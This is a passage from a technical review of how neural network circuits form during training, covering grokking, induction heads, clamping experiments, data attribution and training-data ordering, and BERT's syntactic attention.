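where $a_j$ is the size of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights. The result is 256 if all neurons are equally strong and 1 if only one has any weight. With Adam, a standard optimizer, and weight decay, the first hidden layer averaged about 154, and some 84 of its neurons were nearly unused. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that each neuron in the layer received one of the same size, the figure rose to 254. The networks still computed with the same kind of waves, and test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%.

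The researchers' explanation is that a neuron stays in use if its gradient is large compared with the decay of its weights. In a network trained the standard way, the number of neurons in use was close to 256 when the network had just fitted its training data, and most of the decline came before test accuracy reached 95%. The unused neurons in the finished network therefore result from the grokking delay, and adding modulo 31 does not require them. Networks that concentrated the computation in fewer neurons later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using idle neurons, while networks that spread it evenly were less affected when the researchers deleted neurons at random.

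Such results limit what we can learn about how a network formed by examining it after training. Sager and colleagues cite work by Manning-Coe and colleagues (2025), who compared networks that grokked with networks that generalized without delay. Both kinds had learned the same features, although they encoded them with different efficiency. In another of Sager and colleagues' experiments, a network grokked under the standard procedure and then trained for a further 30,000 epochs with equalized gradients. Its weights spread out over the neurons while test accuracy stayed above 95%, so the final weights no longer showed the concentrated circuit that had first solved the task. The equations of He and colleagues also drive almost every initial misalignment to zero, so a neuron whose phases began far apart ends up looking like one whose phases were aligned from the start.

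## Which parts of an induction circuit form first, and what sets off the sudden change?

An induction circuit needs attention heads in two different layers, and a head in either layer appears to be of little use until the other one works. The circuit therefore cannot form the way theories of modular addition describe, where most neurons settle on a frequency independently. Researchers have studied how the pair forms during training by observing language models, by holding parts of the circuit fixed while the rest learns, and by deriving the course of training in simplified networks.

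### The circuit on a short sequence

In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, A and B are pictures and 0 and 1 are labels. The task is to give the label of the last picture. The label 0 followed the first A, so the answer is 0. If the labels are reassigned in every sequence, the network can find the answer only from the sequence itself.

Before the first layer, the position of 0 holds no information about A, and the last A holds none about 0. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and adds a copy of the information there to the current position's residual stream. The position of 0 then holds "0, preceded by A", and the position of 1 holds "1, preceded by B".

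In the second layer, the induction head's query at the last A matches the key at the position marked "preceded by A", so the head attends to the 0 there. It copies the 0 to the output, which raises the logit for that label. A single ordinary layer cannot do this, because the match depends on information that an earlier head has to move to that position first.

The residual stream at the position of 0 contains the label and the record of A added together. The second-layer head must also take its key from the record and its value from the label, which researchers call routing.

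Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, such a head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and it must raise that token's logit. Different mechanisms can produce this behaviour, so two induction heads may have formed from different parts. In GPT-2, for example, they saw evidence of a circuit in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends one place further along.

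### The phase change in language models

Olsson and colleagues followed one training run for each of 34 transformers. They measured in-context learning, which is the use of earlier text to predict later text without changing the weights, as the loss at the 50th token of a passage minus the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed constant. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average.

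Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. For the large models, this window was roughly the first 1–2% of training. One-layer models had neither the bump nor the heads. The change in predictions also looked like the effect of a copying mechanism. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at predicting "Dursley" when the name recurred, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

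This shows only that the changes coincided in time, and Olsson and colleagues call the evidence correlational. The models might have learned then to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, so the timing there is less exact than it looks. They did rule out one outside cause, since no scheduled change in step size or weight decay matched the window.

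To test the link more directly, they changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a trainable number between 0 and 1. With these "smeared keys", the key at 0 can contain information about A without a previous-token head. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. As Barez and colleagues point out, removing heads from a finished model could not have shown that the circuit's formation caused the ability.

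The experiment shows that limited access to the previous token was holding back in-context learning. It is weaker evidence about induction heads in particular, because smeared keys would help any mechanism that uses the previous token.

Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
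|---|---|---|---|
| Timing during training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing heads | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |
| Induction heads that also translate or match patterns | – | – | Plausibility |
| Reverse-engineered weights | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
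| Similar training curves at all sizes | – | – | Analogy |

Their caution about large models was justified, since Yin and Steinhardt later ablated induction heads and found that they played little specific role in models above one billion parameters. But Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks specified by examples in the prompt, so induction heads could still account for the lower loss at the 500th token.

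### Holding part of a network fixed while the rest learns

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the sudden change in a setting where they could intervene throughout training. They trained transformers with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs on sequences like A 0 B 1 A, where the letters stand for pictures and the numbers for labels. The pictures were handwritten characters, one from each of 50 classes, which a separate, pretrained image network converted into vectors. There were five labels, and every sequence paired labels with pictures at random. This gave 78,400 different training sequences.

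The loss soon fell to 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and stayed there for a long time. Accuracy on this plateau was 50%, compared with 20% for guessing among five labels. The network had learned to favour the two labels in the sequence but could not tell which was correct. The loss then dropped abruptly and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The induction heads formed during this drop. The network did well on new characters and on pairs of labels it had never seen together, so it had learned a general procedure.

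To find out what delayed the sudden change, Singh and colleagues introduced *clamping*, which sets chosen activations to prescribed values from the first step of training while gradient descent trains everything else. For example, if they force a second-layer head to attend to the correct label in every sequence, the network has only copying left to learn. The loss curve then shows how copying develops on its own.

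Ablating a finished checkpoint cannot show what delayed each part of the circuit earlier in training. For this reason, Singh and colleagues class progress measures as correlational, even when each measurement intervenes on a checkpoint.

Clamping activations was necessary because fixing weights gave misleading results. A new network given the first-layer weights of a trained one learned its second layer much faster if both networks had started from the same random weights, even though all the donor networks had working previous-token heads. The difference probably arises because the first layer writes its record of the previous token to a part of the residual stream that depends on the starting weights. A second layer with a different start has to learn where to read it.

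### How a product of smooth parts produces a jump

Singh and colleagues illustrate the plateau with a toy model whose output is the product of three learned parts. They use vectors, but single numbers are enough to show the effect. Let the parts be $a$, $b$ and $c$, with a target output of 1 and the loss $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

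and matching equations for $b$ and $c$. Each part grows slowly as long as the other two are small. Suppose that every part starts at 0.1 unless it is clamped to its final value of 1:

| Parts still learning | Output at the start | Time to reach 0.1 | Time to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.2 |

In every row, the output takes about two units of time to climb from 0.1 to 0.9. Clamping mainly shortens the wait before this climb. With all three parts learning, each has only doubled by time 5, to 0.2, and the output is still 0.008. The parts grow continuously, and no new event sets off the jump. Barak and colleagues found the same kind of accelerating growth on parities.

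When two parts are clamped, the remaining one approaches its final value along a smooth exponential curve, with no plateau. Singh and colleagues used this as their criterion for a basic part of the circuit. If a plateau remained, they concluded that the unclamped computation still contained parts whose learning depended on one another.

The toy model also shows how a progress measure can hide this. At time 5 of the ordinary run, $a$ is 0.2, so setting $b$ and $c$ to 1 in that checkpoint gives an output of 0.2. Across later checkpoints, $a$ would jump. But if $b$ and $c$ are held at 1 from the start of training, $a$ reaches 0.994 by time 5. Singh and colleagues observed the same difference in the real network. When they corrected the attention pattern in successive checkpoints, copying seemed to appear suddenly, but when they clamped that pattern throughout training, the network learned copying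 smoothly.

### What each clamp did to the jump

The table lists the clamps on the circuit of the strongest induction head. The previous-token step includes attending to the previous position and carrying its content forward.

| Held fixed throughout training | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention of one first-layer head | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop, slightly shifted |
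| Previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a sharper drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token barely changed when the jump happened, which is surprising if one thinks of learning that pattern as the main obstacle. Forcing all eight first-layer heads into the pattern slowed learning severely, probably because some of them help with copying. The intervention had a large effect only when the researchers also carried the previous token's content forward separately from the label, so that the second layer could read it easily. Smeared keys put the previous token's information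 directly into the key, which may explain why they made the change happen earlier in language models.

From these results, Singh and colleagues divide the circuit into three subcircuits: the previous-token step, the matching of queries to keys, and copying. Earlier researchers concentrated on the first two and assumed that copying was easy, since the head only has to pass on the label it attends to. The clamps show that copying takes time to learn and that the other parts form only after it has been learned. Even at the end of training, most heads copied imperfectly. When the researchers kept one head at a time and gave it perfect attention, its accuracy was usually far from 100%.

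The same three subcircuits appeared in runs from five random starting points. An experiment that clamped one head to partly correct attention patterns of varying strength makes the interpretation more convincing. As the pattern grew weaker, the loss curve changed gradually from a smooth exponential back to a plateau and a drop, as expected from a product of parts.

The same experiment shows that a clamp can create a circuit that would not normally form. When Singh and colleagues forced the head to attend only to the wrong label, the network still solved the task by copying both labels from the sequence and subtracting the wrong one. They sometimes saw such "anti-induction" heads in ordinary training with only two labels in total, but not with more. Clamping shows how fast one part of a circuit can learn when the other parts already work perfectly. In an ordinary run the other parts work poorly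 at first, so how fast a part learns under clamping does not establish when it forms in ordinary training.

The previous-token clamp also makes the task somewhat easier, because the second layer receives the label and the record of the picture separately and does not have to pull apart their sum. The remaining plateau persisted despite this help, so it is still good evidence that matching and copying depend on each other. The exact number of iterations is a less reliable measure of how much of the delay the previous-token step causes.

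### Many heads where one would do

The finished network had several induction heads, although the task needs only one. Removing any single second-layer head other than the strongest had almost no effect on accuracy. Accuracy was about 98% when only the strongest head was removed, and also when it was the only one kept. The weaker heads together could therefore replace the strongest.

To test whether the extra heads had mattered during training, Singh and colleagues then trained the network eight more times from the same starting weights, each time with only one second-layer head active. The network learned the task almost perfectly with each head, but the jump came later than in the full network. The extra heads therefore sped up learning but weren't necessary for it.

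The head that learned fastest when trained alone was also the first to form and the strongest in the full network, as one would expect if the heads competed to reduce the loss. But learning speed does not explain the rest of the order, since the head that formed second in the full network was the third slowest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues considered whether later heads form to correct the errors of earlier ones. One test supported this for copying, where two later heads made almost no mistakes on the labels that the strongest head copied worst. Other tests gave evidence against it, and the researchers left the question open.

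The first layer was also redundant, with three previous-token heads. Each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads to some degree, and some induction heads could use more than one. The other five first-layer heads supplied information for copying. Ablations that preserved the second layer's attention patterns confirmed this division. Removing the three previous-token heads left accuracy at 99.85%, but removing the other five reduced it to 34.27%.

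This redundancy complicates any claim about when a single induction circuit formed, because dating one head dates only one route through the network. The full network may already solve part of the task by another route, and the chosen head may form earlier than it would have without the other heads.

### Output first, previous-token attention last

Clamping identifies parts that depend on one another, but not the order in which they form in an ordinary run. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, derived an order from a small mathematical model of the circuit. The model was based on experiments on a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, followed by a three-layer classifier. A typical sequence contained eight items with their labels, followed by a target item, and there were 32 possible labels.

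This network also improved slowly before it improved abruptly. During the slow phase, it learned to pick one of the labels in the sequence at random, which raised its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. First-layer attention to the previous token and second-layer attention to the correct label appeared only at the abrupt transition.

Reddy represents the circuit with three numbers, all zero at the start of training. The strength of the output step is $\xi$, the strength of matching is $\alpha$, and the strength of previous-token attention is $\beta$. With $N$ item–label pairs in the sequence and $L$ labels altogether,

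$$y = \alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+N}, \qquad z = \xi\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad z' = \xi\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}$$

$$\text{loss} = \log\!\left(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(L-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the sequence, and $z'$ is its lead over labels that are not in it. The fraction in $y$ is the share of a label's first-layer attention that goes to the item just before it.

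The order of learning follows from where each number appears. At the start, $y$ and $z$ are zero, and $z'$ is $\xi/(2N+1)$. Increasing $\xi$ therefore reduces the loss at once by making the absent labels less probable. The matching strength $\alpha$ has an effect only when $\xi$ is nonzero, because everything that depends on $y$ is multiplied by $\xi$. Similarly, $\beta$ matters only once $\alpha$ has grown. Reddy calls this structure nested logits and describes the result as a cliff in the loss landscape. The loss is nearly flat while $\xi$ grows, so learning is slow at first, and then $\alpha$ and $\beta$ rise quickly.

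If the slow phase helps the circuit form, training without that phase should be less reliable. Reddy tested this by making every label appear once in every sequence, so there were no absent labels to rule out. Then $L=N$, the last term of the loss vanishes, and even $\xi$ has no gradient at the start. Only two of six runs found the induction solution, and the other four settled on a worse one. Reddy also tested an alternative explanation, that the network must first learn to attend to labels in general. When Reddy prevented this in a reduced version of the network, the abrupt transition still occurred.

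Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, show that the three parts arise from gradient descent, whereas Reddy built them into the model. They simplified a two-layer transformer so that it keeps each layer's output separate. They prove that if this network starts from zero weights and trains on suitably symmetric data, its weights can vary in only 19 ways, however large it is. In their experiments, only three of these grew large: previous-token attention, matching and output. When they kept the other 16 fixed, training followed nearly the same course but slightly faster.

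Muşat and colleagues prove that when output, matching, and previous-token attention are the only trainable parts, they form in that order. The time until output forms grows in proportion to the number of item–label pairs, and the times until the other two form grow with the square of that number.

The parts form in the reverse of the order in which they run in the finished circuit, and the sequence A 0 B 1 A shows how this can happen. An untrained attention head averages over all the positions it can attend to, so its output contains a little of the correct label. Passing this average to the output already reduces the loss. In the first layer, an untrained head at 0 can attend to two positions, A and 0, and receives one half of A. At 1 it can attend to four positions and receives one quarter of A. The label 0, which belongs to A, therefore carries a stronger trace of A than the label 1 does,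 and this difference is enough for matching to begin. Once matching works, sharpening that trace reduces the loss a great deal, so previous-token attention develops quickly.

A part can begin to form before the part that supplies its input works properly. In this model the previous-token head did not come first, though someone who inferred the history from the finished network might reasonably guess that it did, because the induction head depends on it.

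The proof assumes small-step gradient descent on the entire data distribution, inputs that do not overlap, and a target that always belongs to the last pair in the sequence. Language models differ in ways that could change the order in which the parts form. For instance, attention to the previous token could form early if it helps a model predict common phrases long before the model has an induction head.

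The results of Singh and colleagues fit this account fairly well. On their 50% plateau, the network already passed labels from the sequence to the output but could not yet select the correct one. Their three subcircuits are closer to the quantities that Reddy tracked than they suggest. Reddy's nested model also has a previous-token step, a matching step and an output step, and Muşat and colleagues equate its three parameters with their own. The studies differ more in method, since Reddy's account predicts the order in which the parts form, while Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments show that each part delays the others.

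### What moves the date

If three parts have to develop together, a change to the data can delay the jump by making any one of them harder to learn. Singh and colleagues found that adding more classes of pictures delayed matching but not copying, presumably because the head has to tell more pictures apart. Adding more labels delayed copying and left matching as fast as before, though some ordinary runs with 15 labels learned as quickly as those with 10. Both changes delayed the jump in the whole network, so its timing alone would not show which part was responsible.

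This is consistent with Reddy's result, in which labels absent from the sequence helped the circuit form. A few absent labels give the output step something useful to learn at the start, but each additional label makes precise copying harder. Singh and colleagues' network always had more labels available than appeared in a sequence, so their experiments varied only the difficulty of copying.

The length of the sequence has a larger effect. On a related recall task, *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measured the length of the plateau for many combinations of vocabulary size $V$ and number of pairs $N$, and fitted

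$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\,V^{0.79}N^{2.25}$$

Doubling the number of pairs multiplies the wait by about 4.8, compared with the factor of 4 predicted by the square law of Muşat and colleagues. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by only 1.7. The agreement on sequence length is encouraging because one exponent comes from a fit to experiments and the other from a proof about a simpler network.

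*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that a simple formula based on batch size and context length predicts when induction heads form in language models, regardless of model size. This is consistent with Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction heads formed in a common window of training across their models. It also suggests that the timing depends more on what each training step contains than on the model's capacity.

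The jump may happen without any special event in the data just before it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training examples that most influenced induction heads were spread evenly over training, even though the heads appeared abruptly. The multiplied-parts account requires only a steady supply of useful examples.

### Parts that were useful before they were joined

Not every circuit forms suddenly. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) traces a circuit for German text through the training checkpoints of Pythia 70M, a small public language model. One neuron is active on German text. Neurons in later layers recognize particular German trigrams (three-token sequences) and raise the logit of the token that completes them. In the finished model, these later neurons respond only if the German neuron is active.

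The German neuron and the trigram neurons both formed early, around checkpoint 10. The German neuron directly raised the logits of common German tokens, while the trigram neurons at first predicted their completions without it. Quirke and colleagues tested the connection by fixing the German neuron at its average activation on English text. Before checkpoint 30, this hardly affected the model's loss on the trigrams. Over the rest of training, the increase in loss grew steadily until it exceeded the model's normal loss on these trigrams.

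When this circuit formed depends on whether one dates its parts or the connection between them. By checkpoint 13, the neuron could already distinguish German from English with an F1 score of 0.9 (F1 combines the rates of false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). But overriding the neuron raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, compared with over 10% at checkpoint 100. Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit, meaning one that training assembles from existing circuits.

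The German circuit's gradual assembly is consistent with the explanation of the jump in induction circuits. The loss plateaus when each part of a circuit needs the others before it can reduce the loss much, but the German neuron and the trigram neurons each reduced the loss on their own. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody clamped the parts of the German circuit during training.

It is less clear why the model connected them, since its predictions of the trigrams hardly improved as the connection grew. Quirke and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the connection reduces interference. A model that stores more patterns than it has neurons must let patterns share neurons, so its representation of a German trigram might become partly active on unrelated text. Requiring the German neuron to be active as well would suppress these false activations.

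The researchers selected trigrams on which the German neuron had a large effect in the finished model, so the results do not describe German trigrams in general. The two parts might also have appeared at the same time because of the training schedule, since the step size was still increasing then. This doubt applies more to the early jump than to the later, gradual connection.

The search also found many German-detecting neurons that are not in the finished circuit. Of the 229 neurons that distinguished German from English well at some checkpoint, most had lost this ability by checkpoint 15. Overriding them had little effect on the loss at any stage, so the model may never have used them much. The connection that did last also formed without visibly changing the loss curve, so a researcher who looked only for bumps in the loss would have missed it. Quirke and colleagues could follow its formation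 because they already knew from the finished model which neurons to override.

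## Can changing the training data bring a circuit on or hold it back?

Checkpoints show when a circuit formed but not why. Clamping can test causes in small networks on artificial tasks. For language models, researchers have instead repeated the training with a change to the text, its order, or the loss function.

### How much repetition a model needs

An induction head is useful only when text repeats itself, so that if token B followed token A once, it tends to follow A again. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained small language models on a billion tokens of web text each, selecting passages to vary the share that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the heads develop faster and end up stronger. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

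They then trained 60 models on artificial text that imitated the pair statistics of English. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier A, and *reliability* is how often B then follows. Heads formed above a boundary that they fitted as

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

B has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are repeats of this kind, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are. In synthetic text where each token was otherwise independent of the one before it, repetition alone did not produce the attention pattern of an induction head, even at the highest rates, although other measures showed some copying.

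The date of formation depended on how much text each training step contained. With $B$ sequences per step and $C$ tokens per sequence, the heads began to form after about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

steps. Doubling the batch size thus brings the heads on in 23% fewer steps, but the model processes 55% more tokens before they appear. Adding model size to the formula did not significantly improve it.

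Predicted and observed dates, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Part of this agreement is automatic, because both figures include the number of tokens per step, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. Aoyama and colleagues also conclude that repetition does not affect the date. Their evidence is a correlation of −0.64 that was not statistically significant, so they could have missed a real effect.

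The heads formed in fewer steps here when sequences were longer, whereas longer sequences extended the plateau on the recall task in *The emergence of sparse attention*. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer passage supplies more text and more repetitions per step but also makes the right earlier token harder to find. The first effect seems to dominate in natural text.

### Scoring training examples by their effect on one head

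Statistics of the whole corpus do not identify the passages that build a particular head. *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, by Jianhui Chen, Yuzhang Luo and Liangming Pan, scores individual training sequences with an influence function, which estimates how some quantity would change if one training example counted slightly more. The usual quantity is the loss on a test example. Chen, Luo and Pan replace it with a measure $f$ of how well one attention head does its job:

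$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training sequence, $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of its loss, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves. All derivatives are with respect to the head's own weights. For an induction head, $f$ is the logit that the head adds directly to the correct token on repeated sequences of random tokens. For a previous-token head, $f$ is the share of the head's attention on the preceding position.

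Suppose a model has a single weight, $f$ rises by 2 for each unit of that weight, and the curvature is 4. The gradient of the sequence's loss is −3, so training on the sequence pushes the weight up. The influence is then $-2 \times \tfrac14 \times (-3) = 1.5$, and the positive sign means the sequence helps the head.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but it hasn't while a head is still forming. $H$ is also too large to invert exactly, so the researchers use a layer-by-layer approximation. The scores are therefore informed guesses about which sequences matter, and only retraining can test them.

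### Retraining with those examples removed or repeated

Chen, Luo and Pan retrained the four smallest Pythia models with the original settings and data order. They scored every sequence from the stretch of training in which the heads formed, and selected roughly the top tenth.

| Model | Steps scored | Sequences scored | Sequences repeated | Repeated at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 900 |
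| 31 million | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 800 |
| 70 million | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 700 |
| 160 million | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 | 600 |

The table gives the settings for induction heads; those for previous-token heads were similar. In one set of runs, the researchers inserted extra copies of the selected sequences at the step in the last column. In another, they cancelled the gradients of these sequences, so the model learned nothing from them. Repeating the sequences made the heads form sooner, and removing them delayed or weakened the heads. Removing or repeating the same number of randomly chosen sequences had almost no effect.

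The chosen stretches of training don't fit the date formula well. All four models had the same batch size and context length, so the formula puts the onset at about step 390 for each. But the smallest model's induction score rose mainly between steps 1,200 and 2,000, while the stretch for the largest ends at step 800. Aoyama and colleagues tested no model below 50 million parameters, so size may matter more among small models than their formula suggests.

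The selected sequences affect how fast the heads form, but the heads can also form from many other parts of the training text. They reached similar final scores whether Chen, Luo and Pan removed the selected sequences or repeated them. The induction score even kept rising when the researchers cancelled the gradients of a random 95% of the sequences. Their description of the selected sequences as both necessary and sufficient for driving the circuit's development is therefore too strong.

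Many of the highest-ranked sequences were repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML source, code, database records and strings of meaningless characters. In one XML file, long encoded blocks recur almost unchanged under different labels. This makes sense for induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, though few people would choose such sequences to train a language model.

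As a stricter control, the researchers inserted other text that matched the selected sequences in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, in entropy and in type of source. The selected sequences still had a larger effect, so the ranking picks out more than repetition.

Chen, Luo and Pan also had a language model describe the patterns in 2,000 top-ranked sequences and write programs that generated new text with the same structure. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the stretch by 10% to 16% in all four models, compared with ordinary training. Since the programs reproduced the form of the sequences but not their meaning, form alone can make induction heads develop faster. The patterns came from the 14-million-parameter model's top-ranked sequences, but they helped the largest model more than patterns from its own top-ranked sequences did.

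Following one head can give a misleading picture of the circuit. Sequences selected for one induction head also affected the others. In the 160-million-parameter model, the intervention weakened some heads and strengthened others. Induction had partly moved between heads, so the 0.26 drop in one head's induction score, taken alone, would overstate the loss.

### Do the heads cause in-context learning?

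In-context learning changed along with the heads. Chen, Luo and Pan measured it on Wikipedia text as the difference between the loss at the 500th token and the average loss over the first 50. Models trained without the selected sequences gained less from the earlier text, and models trained on extra copies gained more. The researchers call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but concede that hidden confounders are possible.

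The experiment shows that the selected text affects both induction heads and in-context learning, but not whether it improves in-context learning *through* the heads. Training on text full of repeated tags and formulas favors any mechanism that uses earlier tokens, so it could improve predictions late in a passage even if induction heads contributed nothing.

The researchers ranked sequences by their effect on one induction head, and the same sequences' scores for most other kinds of head were about ten times smaller. This is evidence for the role of induction heads, but the comparison covers only attention heads, and the scores leave out indirect effects. For example, a sequence may strengthen a previous-token head whose output several later heads use.

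A more decisive experiment would repeat the same text while preventing induction heads from forming. If in-context learning still improved, induction heads could not be the only mechanism behind the improvement. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations suggest that the result may depend on the model's size and the kind of in-context learning.

### Acting on the structure and leaving the text alone

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment of this kind on a different structure. They trained BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads come to specialize in grammatical relations. For example, one may attend from a noun to its adjectives, and another from a verb to its object.

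In ordinary training, this syntactic attention appeared abruptly, during a steep drop in the loss. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. This order suggests that the attention pattern supports the grammatical ability. But among runs from different random starting points, those with more syntactic attention did not do better on BLiMP, which is a reason to doubt the link.

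To test it, the researchers added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{original}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j)$$

$D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes attention between grammatically related words, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. Every run uses the same text. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three starting points. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, used here to test the models after further training.

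| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Penalizing syntactic attention reduced the BLiMP score from 74% to 67% and removed the sudden improvement. The penalty also made the model worse overall, which might explain the lower score. The second row is evidence against this, because rewarding syntactic attention raised the loss even more but left the BLiMP score unchanged.

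Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability. Guessing would score 50%, though, so it is safer to say that some of the ability depends on syntactic attention. They acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent part of what it needs. Extra syntactic attention also does not raise the score. The penalty discourages any strong attention between related words, whatever its purpose, so the lower score could come from losing the exchange of information between those words rather than from lacking specialized heads.

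The last row shows that a structure can be useful in the end but hinder training at first. When the researchers used a penalty to suppress syntactic attention from the start, the loss dropped early, at about step 6,000, which they attribute to a competing strategy. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps made syntactic attention appear earlier and more strongly once they lifted the penalty. When they kept the penalty on well past step 6,000, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never happened. Lifting it in the middle of the early drop produced the worst models.

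The benefit of brief suppression is less certain than the harm of long suppression. The researchers chose to suppress for 3,000 steps because that gave the lowest loss at step 100,000, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

### An early start that still shows at 100 billion tokens

If altered text only changes how soon the heads form, the benefit might disappear once ordinary training catches up. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it twice on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same initial weights and settings. Only the order of the examples differed, and the mix of sources at each point in training was the same in both runs.

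One run began with 1.2 billion tokens of sequences that the researchers expected to build an induction circuit. They chose these sequences using scores from *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, which they calculated on a separate 350-million-parameter model. The first 40% of these tokens ranked high for both the previous-token step and matching, and the rest ranked high for matching. The other run included the same sequences at ordinary points in training.

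At 100 billion tokens, perplexity ($e$ raised to the average loss, so lower is better) was 12.503 with the early stretch and 12.558 without it, a difference of 0.4%. By 82 billion tokens, the model with the early stretch had already passed the other's final result, and it ended ahead on all six kinds of text.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues ran several controls on shorter training:

| What they varied | Model and length | Perplexity |
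|---|---|---|
| Order of the selected text | 160 million, 2.5 billion tokens | Planned order 7.669, interleaved 7.687, reversed 7.702 |
| Length of the early stretch | 1.5 billion, 3 billion tokens | None 25.92; 0.3 billion 25.85; 0.6 billion 25.74; 1.2 billion 25.68; 2 billion 25.78 |

They also compared sequences that scored high while the circuit was forming in the scoring model with sequences that scored high after that model finished training. The first set led to lower loss, which suggests that a finished network is not the best model for identifying the examples that help build its circuits. The differences in the table are small, and each figure comes from one run. The ranking of the orders was reversed for web text.

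The comparison at 100 billion tokens also has only one run for each order. At 3 billion tokens, where the researchers used three starting points, the advantage was between 1.0% and 1.6%. By the end it had evidently shrunk to 0.4%, and without repeated runs it is hard to know whether that exceeds the normal variation between runs. The model with the early stretch led at every evaluation late in training, but these evaluations all measure the same two runs, so they do not replace runs from other starting points.

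It is also unclear whether the circuit causes the lasting advantage. Matching developed earlier in the model with the early stretch, but that lead was gone by 100 billion tokens when the researchers measured both models by a fixed standard. None of the heads that ranked highest early in training was still among the top eight at the end. The early circuit may have helped the model learn other things that lasted, or the selected text may have been good early training material for unrelated reasons. To separate these explanations, researchers could give a third model an early stretch of text selected just as strictly but without reference to any circuit.

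### Side effects and cost

In BERT's training checkpoints, syntactic attention appeared before grammatical ability, but comparing runs showed no relation between the two. Only retraining the model, not ablating it after training, could show that holding back syntactic attention also held back grammatical ability.

A change to the training text is harder to interpret than a penalty, because each passage trains many circuits at once. Chen, Luo and Pan checked for broad side effects and found that repeating the selected sequences did not noticeably harm general language modelling or the recall of facts. This makes it less likely that the repetition disturbed training in general, but these checks would not show whether the same text had also strengthened a second circuit.

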